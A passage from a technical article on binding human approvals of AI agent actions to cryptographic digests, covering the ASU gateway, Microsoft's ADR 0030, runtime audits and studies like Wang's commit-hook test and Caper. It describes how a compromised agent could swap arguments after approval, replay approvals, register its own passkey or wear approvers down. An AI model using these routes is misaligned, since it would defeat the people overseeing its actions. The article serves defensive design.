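In the procedure above, the agent sends its call again after approval, and the enforcement point recomputes the digest and compares it with the approved one. Alternatively, the enforcement point can store the approved manifest and execute that copy, so the agent sends only the approval's identifier.

Recomputing the hash suits systems in which one program approves the action and another executes it. The executor needs the approved digest but not a copy of the manifest, which may be large or confidential. However, both programs must canonicalize the manifest identically, as AegisAgent's four implementations must.

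A stored manifest avoids most of that trouble. The agent also can't change the arguments after approval, because the enforcement point doesn't take them from the agent. But attackers can target the store instead. When Kodathala and colleagues tested Google's Agent Development Kit, it rejected all five mismatched confirmations sent through its normal interface, but anyone who could write to its session store could still substitute arguments. The enforcement point should therefore hash the stored manifest again after loading it, and keep the approved digest where no single person or program can change both the digest and the manifest.

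Storing the manifest doesn't prevent the files and targets it refers to from changing. So in either design, the enforcement point still has to protect or recheck the files, and check the database's identity and the preconditions.

If the gateway ignores whatever the agent resubmits, only the approved action can run, but the agent may misunderstand what ran. Suppose the agent notices a mistake while the approval is pending and resubmits the migration for `customers`. If the gateway silently runs the stored `orders` migration, the agent may report that it has migrated `customers`, and nobody wanted the `orders` migration any more. It is better to execute only the stored manifest, but also to compare any arguments the agent sends and refuse if they differ.

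### ASU's protocol

ASU combines the two designs. The agent holds a session token that lets it submit calls but not approve them. When it submits a call, the gateway builds the descriptor, computes its digest h, and applies a policy that allows the call, denies it or requires approval. If the call needs approval, the gateway stores it and returns HTTP status 202 (request accepted but not completed) with only an approval identifier.

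When the person confirms the card with a passkey, the phone signs a challenge c, which the gateway computes as

c = H(JCS({tag, digest: h, approval_id, nonce, grant_digest})).

`grant_digest` is empty unless the person also allows similar actions. The approval identifier ties the signature to this request, so a signature for one request can't be used to approve a second request with the same content. The named JSON fields keep the values distinct.

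The gateway verifies the signature with the person's public key, checks that it came from the expected website and that the phone verified its user, and then keeps it as a receipt. When the agent returns with the identifier, the gateway changes the approval's status from approved to consumed in one indivisible step and executes the stored descriptor. If the agent also sends arguments and their digest differs from h, the gateway replies with status code 409 (a conflict) and the reason `effect_mismatch`, and runs nothing.

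In another mode, the gateway issues a short-lived signed token instead of executing the action itself. The token contains h, the intended recipient, an expiry time and a unique identifier. The service that performs the action verifies the token and accepts each identifier only once. This moves the final check to the service, as Schrock recommends.

All this adds little delay. On a laptop, the gateway took a median of 3.5 milliseconds to return a call that needed approval and another 3.4 milliseconds to verify the passkey's signature. Evaluating the policy took 36 microseconds. Each figure comes from 300 runs and excludes network delay and the person's reading time. The figures underestimate the delay for an action like the migration, because ASU's descriptor doesn't include digests of file contents. At 500 megabytes per second, hashing a 100-megabyte project would add 200 milliseconds, which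 is still far less than the time a person needs to read the card.

### Microsoft's ADR 0030

Microsoft adopted a similar protocol for its Agent Governance Toolkit on 11 June 2026, specified in an architecture decision record, ADR 0030. As Kodathala and colleagues describe it, the toolkit hashes the whole action in JCS form, checks the approval at execution, and lets it be used only once. If the action has changed, the toolkit refuses it with the reason `action_digest_mismatch`. It also keeps a log in which each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so later edits can be detected.

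A language model can advise, but the protocol doesn't count its output as human approval. If the policy requires human approval, the action waits until a person approves it.

ADR 0030 and ASU bind the action in much the same way, and Kodathala and colleagues describe the core constructions as essentially the same, but the approvals differ. ASU includes a signature from the approver's own device, which ADR 0030 doesn't require. ADR 0030 also leaves the card and the location of the approval screen to the application that uses the toolkit, so a company could adopt it and still show its staff the agent's own description, or run the approval screen on a machine that the agent controls.

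### What a refusal should do

If the digests differ, the enforcement point should run nothing, not even preparatory steps. If the migration begins by disabling a scheduled backup, the check has to come before that. An action with several steps needs one manifest covering all of them and a check before the first step.

It should then find out which field changed. Nobody can tell this from the two digests, so the enforcement point has to keep the approved manifest as well. If someone edited `orders.sql` after the approval, the refusal could look like this:

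```
{
  "executed": false,
  "reason": "digest_mismatch",
  "changed": [
    {"field": "files.project.tree_sha256", "path": "sql/orders.sql"}
  ],
  "new_request": "req-0413"
}
```

The sample code from UT Austin returns a similar packet with the reason, the state that the program observed, and a proposed new request that it has not executed. Toraman requires a mismatch to produce its own machine-readable failure instead of a general "invalid" result. Bernstein, software that posts agents' approval cards in a chat, records the reason `hash_mismatch` if a decision contains a hash that doesn't belong to any card it issued. Operators can search for this reason to separate possible tampering from expired approvals and network errors.

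The agent has to be told that the migration didn't run, or it may carry on as if it had. The old and new values can contain private data, so they belong on the approver's card, not in the message to the agent.

The new request needs a new decision, even if the change is small. Its card should show that it replaces an earlier request and what changed. Otherwise the developer sees an almost identical prompt a few minutes after the first, and may assume that the first click didn't register. The system should also cancel the old approval when it creates the replacement. If both stayed valid, the agent could run both versions of the migration.

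A requester could use repeated mismatches to wear the approver down. ASU merges identical retries, allows only one pending card per session, and locks out the requester after three denials.

According to the UT Austin slides, if nobody is available to approve the new request, their absence must never count as permission. The slides allow a separate "break-glass" path for authorizing actions in an emergency, with stronger identity checks, more logging and a review afterwards.

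### Errors are refusals too

The enforcement point may be unable to finish the comparison at all. A program that tries to be helpful could then guess, and each guess can let an unapproved action through:

| Problem | Tempting shortcut | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| The call has an unknown field, `dry_run` | Ignore the field | Approval of a simulation permits the real migration |
| The manifest uses an unsupported schema version | Apply the rules of the version the program supports | A missing `env` field means "inherit everything" instead of "start with nothing" |
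| The program can't read `settings.toml` | Record the file as empty | The file can change while its recorded digest stays the same |
| The canonicalizer stops with an error | Hash an empty string | Every manifest that causes an error has the same digest |

In the last two rows the digests match, so the log shows a successful check. The error therefore has to stop the process both when the system first builds the manifest, before anyone sees a card, and at execution.

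A system is fail-closed if it blocks an action when something goes wrong, and fail-open if it lets the action proceed. AegisAgent's *ADR-0005* (2026) makes failing closed the general rule for unknown, ambiguous and unreachable states. Its examples include an unrecognized tool, a gateway that doesn't respond, and a hash that doesn't match the approval. Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records* lists a similar decision for policy evaluation errors.

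A failure to record the approval should also stop the action. In the earlier TYPO3 design, the function that saved the approval caught every error, logged a warning and let execution continue. An approved destructive action could therefore run without any record of who had approved it.

Failing closed means that an outage in the approval service stops every action that depends on it. Microsoft's proposal for agents on its Foundry platform makes refusal the default but lets operators explicitly choose to fail open. Failing open may be reasonable for reading public web pages, but for the production migration it would let an attacker avoid the check simply by crashing the approval service.

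### Allowing for harmless changes

Exact comparison rejects many changes that no approver would mind. The agent might reduce the migration's batch size because the database is busy, or fix a typo in an email. Each change would need a new approval prompt.

The difficulty is deciding which changes made after approval are harmless. Even a small change can matter, since removing a few spaces from a Python file can make it delete orders without a backup. In an exercise in the UT Austin slides, an agent publishes grades for 120 students, and one score changes after approval. That score is less than 1% of the data, but it is the student's whole result, and the slides list changed scores among the reasons to reject an approval. A language model could judge each change, but then the approval would cover whatever the model accepted, and a hostile agent could write its changes to get the model to accept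 them.

The approver can avoid this problem by agreeing in advance which fields may vary and how far. For the migration, the manifest could free the batch size:

```
"argv": ["python3", "migrate.py", "--table", "orders",
         "--batch-size", {"free": "integer", "min": 100, "max": 5000}]
```

The card shows the range, and the digest covers it. When the call arrives with a batch size of 800, the enforcement point checks that 800 is within the approved range, replaces the number with the range from the approved manifest, and then hashes the manifest. It may make this substitution because it has already checked the actual value. A batch size of 20,000 fails the range check, and a different table changes the digest.

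More generally, let M be the approved manifest, F the set of free fields, and B(f) the permitted values of a free field f. A later manifest M′ is acceptable if

- M′(f) = M(f) for every field f outside F, and
- M′(f) is in B(f) for every field f in F.

With no free fields, this is the ordinary exact comparison.

ASU's grants work on this principle. The gateway, not the agent, builds the grant from the approved descriptor, and the person's signature covers its digest. The only fields that can vary are amounts, up to a limit, and free text, up to a certain length. Recipients, accounts, paths and web addresses are always fixed. Each grant applies to one tool in one session and has both an overall limit and a limit on uses. Without the overall limit, permission to pay up to €50 ten times would be permission to pay €500.

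Free text needs more caution than a number because a length limit doesn't prevent the agent from replacing a polite reminder with a false statement to the same recipient. A field that has no effect on the action, such as an internal request number, is better left out of the manifest than included and allowed to vary.

### A stored digest or a signature

After the developer approves the migration, the gateway can save the digest in a database, with the developer's name and an expiry time. This is enough if the gateway both checks the digest and runs the action, nobody else can write to the database, and nobody outside the company needs proof of the approval. The protection comes from access control, so an agent that could write to the database could approve its own requests.

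If the approval has to pass through places that others can write to, the record needs cryptographic protection. The options differ in who could create a false approval:

| Protection of the record | Who could create a false approval |
|---|---|
| Database permissions | Anyone who can write to the database |
| Keyed hash (HMAC) | Anyone with the shared key, including the program that checks it |
| Gate's signature | Anyone who controls the gate's signing key |
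| Approver's signature | Anyone who can use the approver's key or register another key in the approver's name |

An HMAC or a gate's signature is enough to protect an approval sent between a company's systems. Neither can prove to an auditor that the company didn't invent the approval, because the company has the key. In their formal analysis, Kodathala and colleagues replaced the passkey in ASU with a shared key. The action stayed bound to the approval, but a third party could no longer establish who had produced the record.

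The drafts by Schrock and Toraman differ here. In Schrock's EP receipts, the approver uses their own key to sign the action's hash together with the policy, the intended recipient, a nonce and an expiry time. The operator of the approval service routes the request but doesn't have the key, so it can't forge the signature. An agent can't approve an action it requested.

A policy can also require several approvers. Every approver then signs the same random value, which identifies the authorization attempt. Without it, someone could combine approvals from different attempts, such as one person's from Monday and another's from Tuesday. The orchestrating service isn't allowed to choose this value.

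In Toraman's NOA design, the gate uses its own key to sign a record that contains the approver's name. The signature shows that the gate issued the record and that nobody has changed it since. Toraman states that it doesn't show that the named person had a key or took part. Someone who controlled the gate could write any name in the field. In the draft, Toraman also assumes that whoever checks the record trusts neither the agent nor the operator of the approval system, so that person needs other evidence that a human approved anything.

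The checker has to verify the signatures before relying on the digest. Toraman tested this with a completely forged approval and execution grant. The digest calculation accepted them, because it only hashes the values it receives, but the signature check rejected them.

An approver's signature also has limits. Schrock's receipt proves that a registered key signed the action, and a separate directory links that key to a person. An operator that controlled the directory could register its own key under the finance director's name, so the party relying on the receipt should choose a directory it trusts independently. ASU has the same problem when a person registers a first passkey, so it requires a one-time code that reaches the person by a route the agent can't use. Someone who checks a receipt offline also can't tell whether the approver's key has since been revoked. Two separate executors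 could each accept the same signed approval once, unless they share a record of used approvals.

For a migration inside one company, storing the digest in a database that only the gateway can write to is probably enough. A passkey signature is worth the extra work if the company also wants to guard against its own administrators, or if a customer or regulator may later ask for proof that a particular person's key approved the change.

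## How well does hash-bound approval work in tests?

In controlled trials, changing an action after approval never worked against ASU. Kodathala and colleagues ran 27,108 scripted trials in which a compromised agent tried one technique at a time against ASU and several weaker designs. The weaker designs ran on the same gateway as ASU, but each left out a particular protection. In the "unbound" design, for example, the person confirmed a session with a passkey, but the approval didn't identify the action. The team judged success by what mock tools recorded, not by the agent's report.

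| What the agent did after approval | Success with unbound approval | Success with ASU |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the action's arguments | 100% | 0% |
| Pointed a symbolic link at another file | 100% | 0% |
| Used one approval for two $80 payments | 100% | 0% |
| Extended a permission for routine emails to a new recipient | 100% | 0% |

A one-time code that the user typed in did no better against changed arguments or a swapped link, because the code doesn't identify the action either.

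Each percentage comes from 20 trials with a simulated approver that overlooks some differences. Zero successes in 20 trials is weak evidence on its own, because a true success rate of up to about 14% could produce it. The stronger reason to believe the result is that ASU executes only its stored copy of the action.

The simulated approver also matters less here than in the tests of the approval card, because the first three attacks begin after the decision. It matters more for the attack on the email permission. With a careless approver, who approves 30% of requests without reading them, that attack succeeded 30% of the time when each email needed its own approval. It succeeded 70% of the time when ASU offered a standing permission, because one careless approval also covered the later emails.

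These trials are good evidence that an agent couldn't replace `orders` with `customers` in the migration. They don't show whether an edit to `orders.sql` would be detected, because ASU's descriptor doesn't include digests of file contents.

Binding also gave no protection against attacks that did not change the approved action. An agent that kept sending harmful requests always got one approved when ASU's request limits were off, and succeeded 45% to 60% of the time when they were on. An agent that split a large payment into pieces too small to need approval succeeded unless the policy also capped the total.

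The gateway made no false refusals in 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, which needed an average of 0.75 prompts each. But a single Python program computed all the digests, so this test couldn't reveal the mismatches that arise when programs in different languages compute them.

### What the proof covers

Trials can only sample the possible attacks, so Kodathala and colleagues also modelled ASU in Tamarin, a program that checks whether a security protocol has a given property in every possible run, with any number of sessions. The modelled agent chooses every tool call, sees everything the gateway returns, and can send the gateway any message, but it can't forge signatures or find hash collisions.

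The team wrote 53 lemmas, which are statements for Tamarin to prove or refute, about ASU and several deliberately weakened versions. Tamarin returned the expected verdict on all 53. Some were expected to be false because the team had removed a protection to confirm that Tamarin would find the resulting attack. The count therefore reflects how thoroughly the team checked the model rather than how many guarantees ASU offers.

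One guarantee, that each approval leads to at most one execution, needs no assumptions about the person or the approval page. The central guarantee, that a person approved the action before it ran, needs three:

| Assumption | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| The person decides from the card's trusted fields | The agent describes a payment of 500 to an attacker as a payment of 5 to Alice, and the person believes the description. The signature still covers the real payment. |
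| Enrolment is closed, so only the phone's owner can register the first passkey | The agent registers its own passkey and approves its own actions. |
| The page that shows the card is honest | The page shows one action and gets the phone to sign another. The signature still identifies the action that runs. |

Dropping the second assumption weakens the scheme most, because the signature then no longer shows that the person's phone took part. A company can secure enrolment and the page through careful engineering, but not the first assumption, which depends on how people read.

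The model also assumes that different descriptors always have different digests. That rules out false matches by definition, so the proof can't detect a lossy normalization or a parser that drops a field. The proof doesn't verify the gateway's roughly 5,600 lines of Python either. An action in the model is little more than a tool, a target and an amount, so if a script or setting changes what the tool does, the model can't represent that change.

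### Ten agent runtimes

Many developers will use whatever approval mechanism their runtime provides, so Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes. They tested nine, replacing the language model with a fixed stand-in to make the results repeatable, and read the code of the tenth, OpenClaw. They could measure binding in eight approval mechanisms.

A mechanism passed if the approved action stayed fixed even when someone else could resume the paused run or write to its saved state. It partly passed if the action stayed fixed when someone else could resume the run, but not when they could write to its saved state.

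| Approval mechanism | Version | Did it bind the action? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 0.23.1 | Yes |
| AutoGen, approval of code | 0.7.5 | Yes |
| MCP Python SDK | 2.3.0 | Yes |
| Google Agent Development Kit | 2.12.0 | Partly |
| LangGraph | 1.2.15 | No |
| Agno | 3.1.3 | No |
| Pydantic AI | 2.56.0 | No |
| CrewAI, check before a tool call | 1.15.27 | No |

AutoGen passed because it runs exactly the code that the person approved, and MCP passed because it keeps the arguments on the server. The test covers only changes made after approval, so MCP passed even though it shows the same prompt for different payments.

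The mechanisms also did not consistently limit an approval to one use. In five of them, the approval had no nonce or expiry of its own, and it was accepted again if someone restored an earlier state of the run. None of the seven mechanisms tested for repeated requests limited the number of pending requests.

The audit covers each runtime's default behaviour, and a careful team can add its own binding, so three passes out of eight is not an estimate of the share of deployed agents that are safe. The results also go out of date quickly. Agno's 3.0 releases executed a call twice if someone submitted the same approval twice, whereas version 3.1.3 executed it once. *Loopjacking* (Kumar, 2026) independently found that comparing the complete action at execution, or preventing changes to pending actions, stopped the substitutions tested in several agent products.

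### The commit that included an extra file

The audit left out proprietary coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) tested Claude Code and found a problem that occurs even when nobody changes the approved command.

The command was `git commit -m "wip"`, which saves a snapshot of the changes that someone has staged, or selected for the commit. Wang's test repository had a hook, a script that Git runs automatically, which staged every changed file before each commit. It also had a file of scratch notes with an unfinished edit. A saved rule allowed the exact text of the command, and the agent received an ordinary coding task with no malicious instructions.

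In 9 of 20 runs (45%, 95% confidence interval 26% to 66%), the commit included the edit to the notes. In another ten runs, the agent tried a narrower command that named only the source file, and Claude Code refused it because the text didn't match the rule. In the last run, the agent never tried to commit. Every successful commit therefore included the extra edit, and the 45% mostly measures how often the agent used the broader command that the rule allowed.

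Wang then built a defence, Approval Token. It is a keyed hash of seven fields: the person, the agent, the session, the tool, the arguments, the scope of the permission and the expiry time. Wang replayed the tool calls from 118 recorded runs through a check of this token and counted how many unwanted results would still have occurred:

| Unwanted result | Without the token | With the token | p |
|---|---|---|---|
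| The commit included the notes | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 1 |
| An approved test command read a file outside its stated scope | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 1 |
| A second agent used the first agent's permission | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 0.0000076 |
| A later session used an earlier session's permission | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0.0000019 |

The p values come from McNemar's exact test, which looks only at runs whose outcome changed. If b runs improved and none got worse,

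p = min(1, 2 × (1/2)^b).

The p-value is 1 with one improved run and 2/2^18, or about 0.0000076, with 18. The session result is less realistic than the agent result because Wang made up the earlier session's identifier instead of recording a real one.

### Why the token didn't help

The token would have stopped only one commit, because the agent had added `&& git status` to the command and the text no longer matched exactly. In the other eight, the agent, session, tool and command all matched the permission, so the token check would have allowed them, and a larger sample wouldn't change that. When Wang ran the check live, it allowed the approved commit and the hook added the notes again.

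Let c be the command, s the state of the machine and repository, and E(c, s) everything that happens when c runs in that state. Let P be the set of effects that the approval permits. The token checks that c is the approved command. What the person needs is that

E(c, s) ⊆ P,

meaning that every effect is one the approval permits. The hook belongs to s, which the token doesn't cover.

The main agent had permission to run a small script, but a helper agent tried to run it instead. The check rejected the attempt because the token included the main agent's identifier, which differed from the helper's. Binding catches an unwanted difference like this when it is in a bound field.

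Wang's percentages don't show how often this happens in real projects, because Wang designed the repositories to include the problem and tested one version of Claude Code with one model. In every run of the main study, the model also received summaries of earlier sessions on the same computer, so the runs weren't fully independent.

It is also debatable whether the extra edit was unapproved. Wang counts an effect as permitted only if the command's text names it or directly produces it. A developer who installed the hook might expect it to run and regard its work as part of any commit, while a colleague who approved the same command without knowing about the hook would not. The enforcement point can't determine from the command's text which of them approved it.

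### Binding the hook as well

Wang's token covers much less than the full migration manifest, which includes the environment, the resolved program and the project files. A manifest for a commit could likewise include digests of the hooks, Git's configuration and every changed file. OpenAI's coding agent Codex does something similar for its own hooks, which are separate from Git's. It stores the hash of each hook the user trusts, and skips a new or changed hook until the user reviews it.

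This would stop an agent from rewriting a hook while an approval is pending. It would not have changed Wang's result, because the hook was there before the permission existed, so its digest would have been the same at approval and at execution. Wang makes the same point about any defence that only looks for changes in the environment.

For an existing hook, the wider manifest helps only if the approval card shows what the hook does, for example "also stages every changed file". A person or program has to work that out from the script, which may call other scripts. The enforcement point could instead skip the hook with Git's `--no-verify` option, but many projects use such hooks to run tests or catch passwords before they enter the repository.

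Database triggers, procedures that PostgreSQL runs automatically when certain changes occur, pose a similar problem for the migration. If the migration updates rows in `orders`, a trigger could also change rows in `customers`. The trigger wouldn't appear in any file in `/srv/shop`, so the root digest R wouldn't cover it. The manifest could include a digest of the table's triggers and the functions they call, but the developer would still need to know what those triggers and functions do.

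### Confining the command

A sandbox limits what a command can reach, even if nobody has listed the command's hooks. Anthropic says Claude Code's sandbox applies these limits to shell commands and the processes they start. A sandbox without access to the protected file would have stopped Wang's test command from reading it. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and the built-in file and web tools run outside it under separate permission rules.

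Anthropic's *sandbox environments* adds that the underlying software blocks writes to a project's `.git/hooks` folder and, unless the user changes a setting, to `.git/config`. An agent in the sandbox therefore can't install a Git hook there, but the project's existing hooks still run.

The commit is harder to confine than the test command because Git has to read the changed files and write to the repository, and the hook can add the notes with that same access. The enforcement point could run the commit in a copy of the repository that contains only the approved changes, so that the hook would have no notes to add. It runs the migration in a similar way, from a read-only copy of the project.

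A sandbox can't distinguish between two uses of the same access. If it lets the migration connect to `db-prod-01`, it can't stop a trigger inside the database from changing `customers`. Database permissions would stop most such triggers if `shop_migrator` had no rights to `customers`, because PostgreSQL normally runs a trigger with the permissions of the login that caused it.

### Approving effects instead of calls

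The most direct response to Wang's result is to work out what the action will do, ask the person to approve that, and check it again before making the action final. The browser design by Irshad and colleagues already includes a simple version of the last step. The browser records the recipient and amount at approval and compares them with the request just before sending it, so changes to the web page in between don't matter.

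*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* (Zhang, 2026) tests a more general version, EffectGuard. Suppose an agent asks to cancel all unpaid orders. At approval there are 12, but by the time the call runs there are 300. The arguments haven't changed, so their digest still matches. EffectGuard does a trial run, shows the resolved effects to the approver, and resolves them again just before execution. It proceeds only if the new effects fall within the approved ones:

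E(c, s′) ⊆ E(c, s),

where s is the state at approval and s′ the state at execution.

This test is looser than comparing digests. If customers pay for two of the 12 orders in the meantime, the list shrinks to ten and its digest would no longer match. EffectGuard would accept the shorter list, since the person has already approved every cancellation on it. The enforcement point must keep the approved list itself, because a digest can't be used to check whether one list contains another.

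Across 1,377 proposals from language models in four simulated settings, approvals tied to the tool, session or arguments let through unsafe, broader effects in 7.8% of cases. EffectGuard let through none and blocked no harmless actions. Tying approval to an exact snapshot of the state was also safe but blocked some harmless actions. The settings were controlled, and EffectGuard depends on a trial run that predicts the real effects.

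The effects of shell commands are harder to predict, so Caper, a system presented in *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), runs each command before seeking approval. Caper takes a snapshot of an isolated container, runs the command there, and gives another language model a short report of the files it changed, the secrets it read and the connections it attempted. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the snapshot. Because an approved command runs only once, no second run can have different effects.

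The team tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that damages files. Each task had a safe twin with the same command and a harmless tool. Without any approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The approving model did much better when it saw what the command had done:

| What the model saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe tasks in which it blocked the command |
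|---|---|---|
| The conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Also its own prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Also the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicted effects prevented slightly more harm, but the model's uncertainty stayed so high that it blocked most of the safe commands. With observed effects, it could tell safe commands from harmful ones. The median approval took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report.

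One task closely resembles the running example. A user asked an agent to run a database migration with `make migrate`, which also dropped three tables. Claude Code's automatic approval mode allowed it. Caper's report showed the database file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the model blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

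That database was a file inside the container. Caper can't undo effects outside the container, so Wu and colleagues disabled the container's network access. The `orders` migration would fail there because it connects to a separate server. A program could also run harmlessly in the trial and cause harm later, and neither of the team's benchmarks included an attacker who adapted to Caper.

No person made any of Caper's decisions, either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, hypothesizes that previews of an action's effects improve decisions and not just confidence, but leaves testing this to future research.

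For the migration, the gateway could combine approval of effects with a hash. It could run the migration on a restored copy of `db-prod-01`, show the developer how the tables, columns and triggers changed, and tie the approval to a digest of the resulting structure as well as to the manifest. At execution, it would run the migration in a transaction, hash the new structure, and commit only if the digest matched. PostgreSQL can undo most structural changes if the transaction doesn't commit. The script would have to leave the final commit to the gateway. The gateway would also need a separate check for deleted or altered rows, because the structure's digest doesn't cover them.
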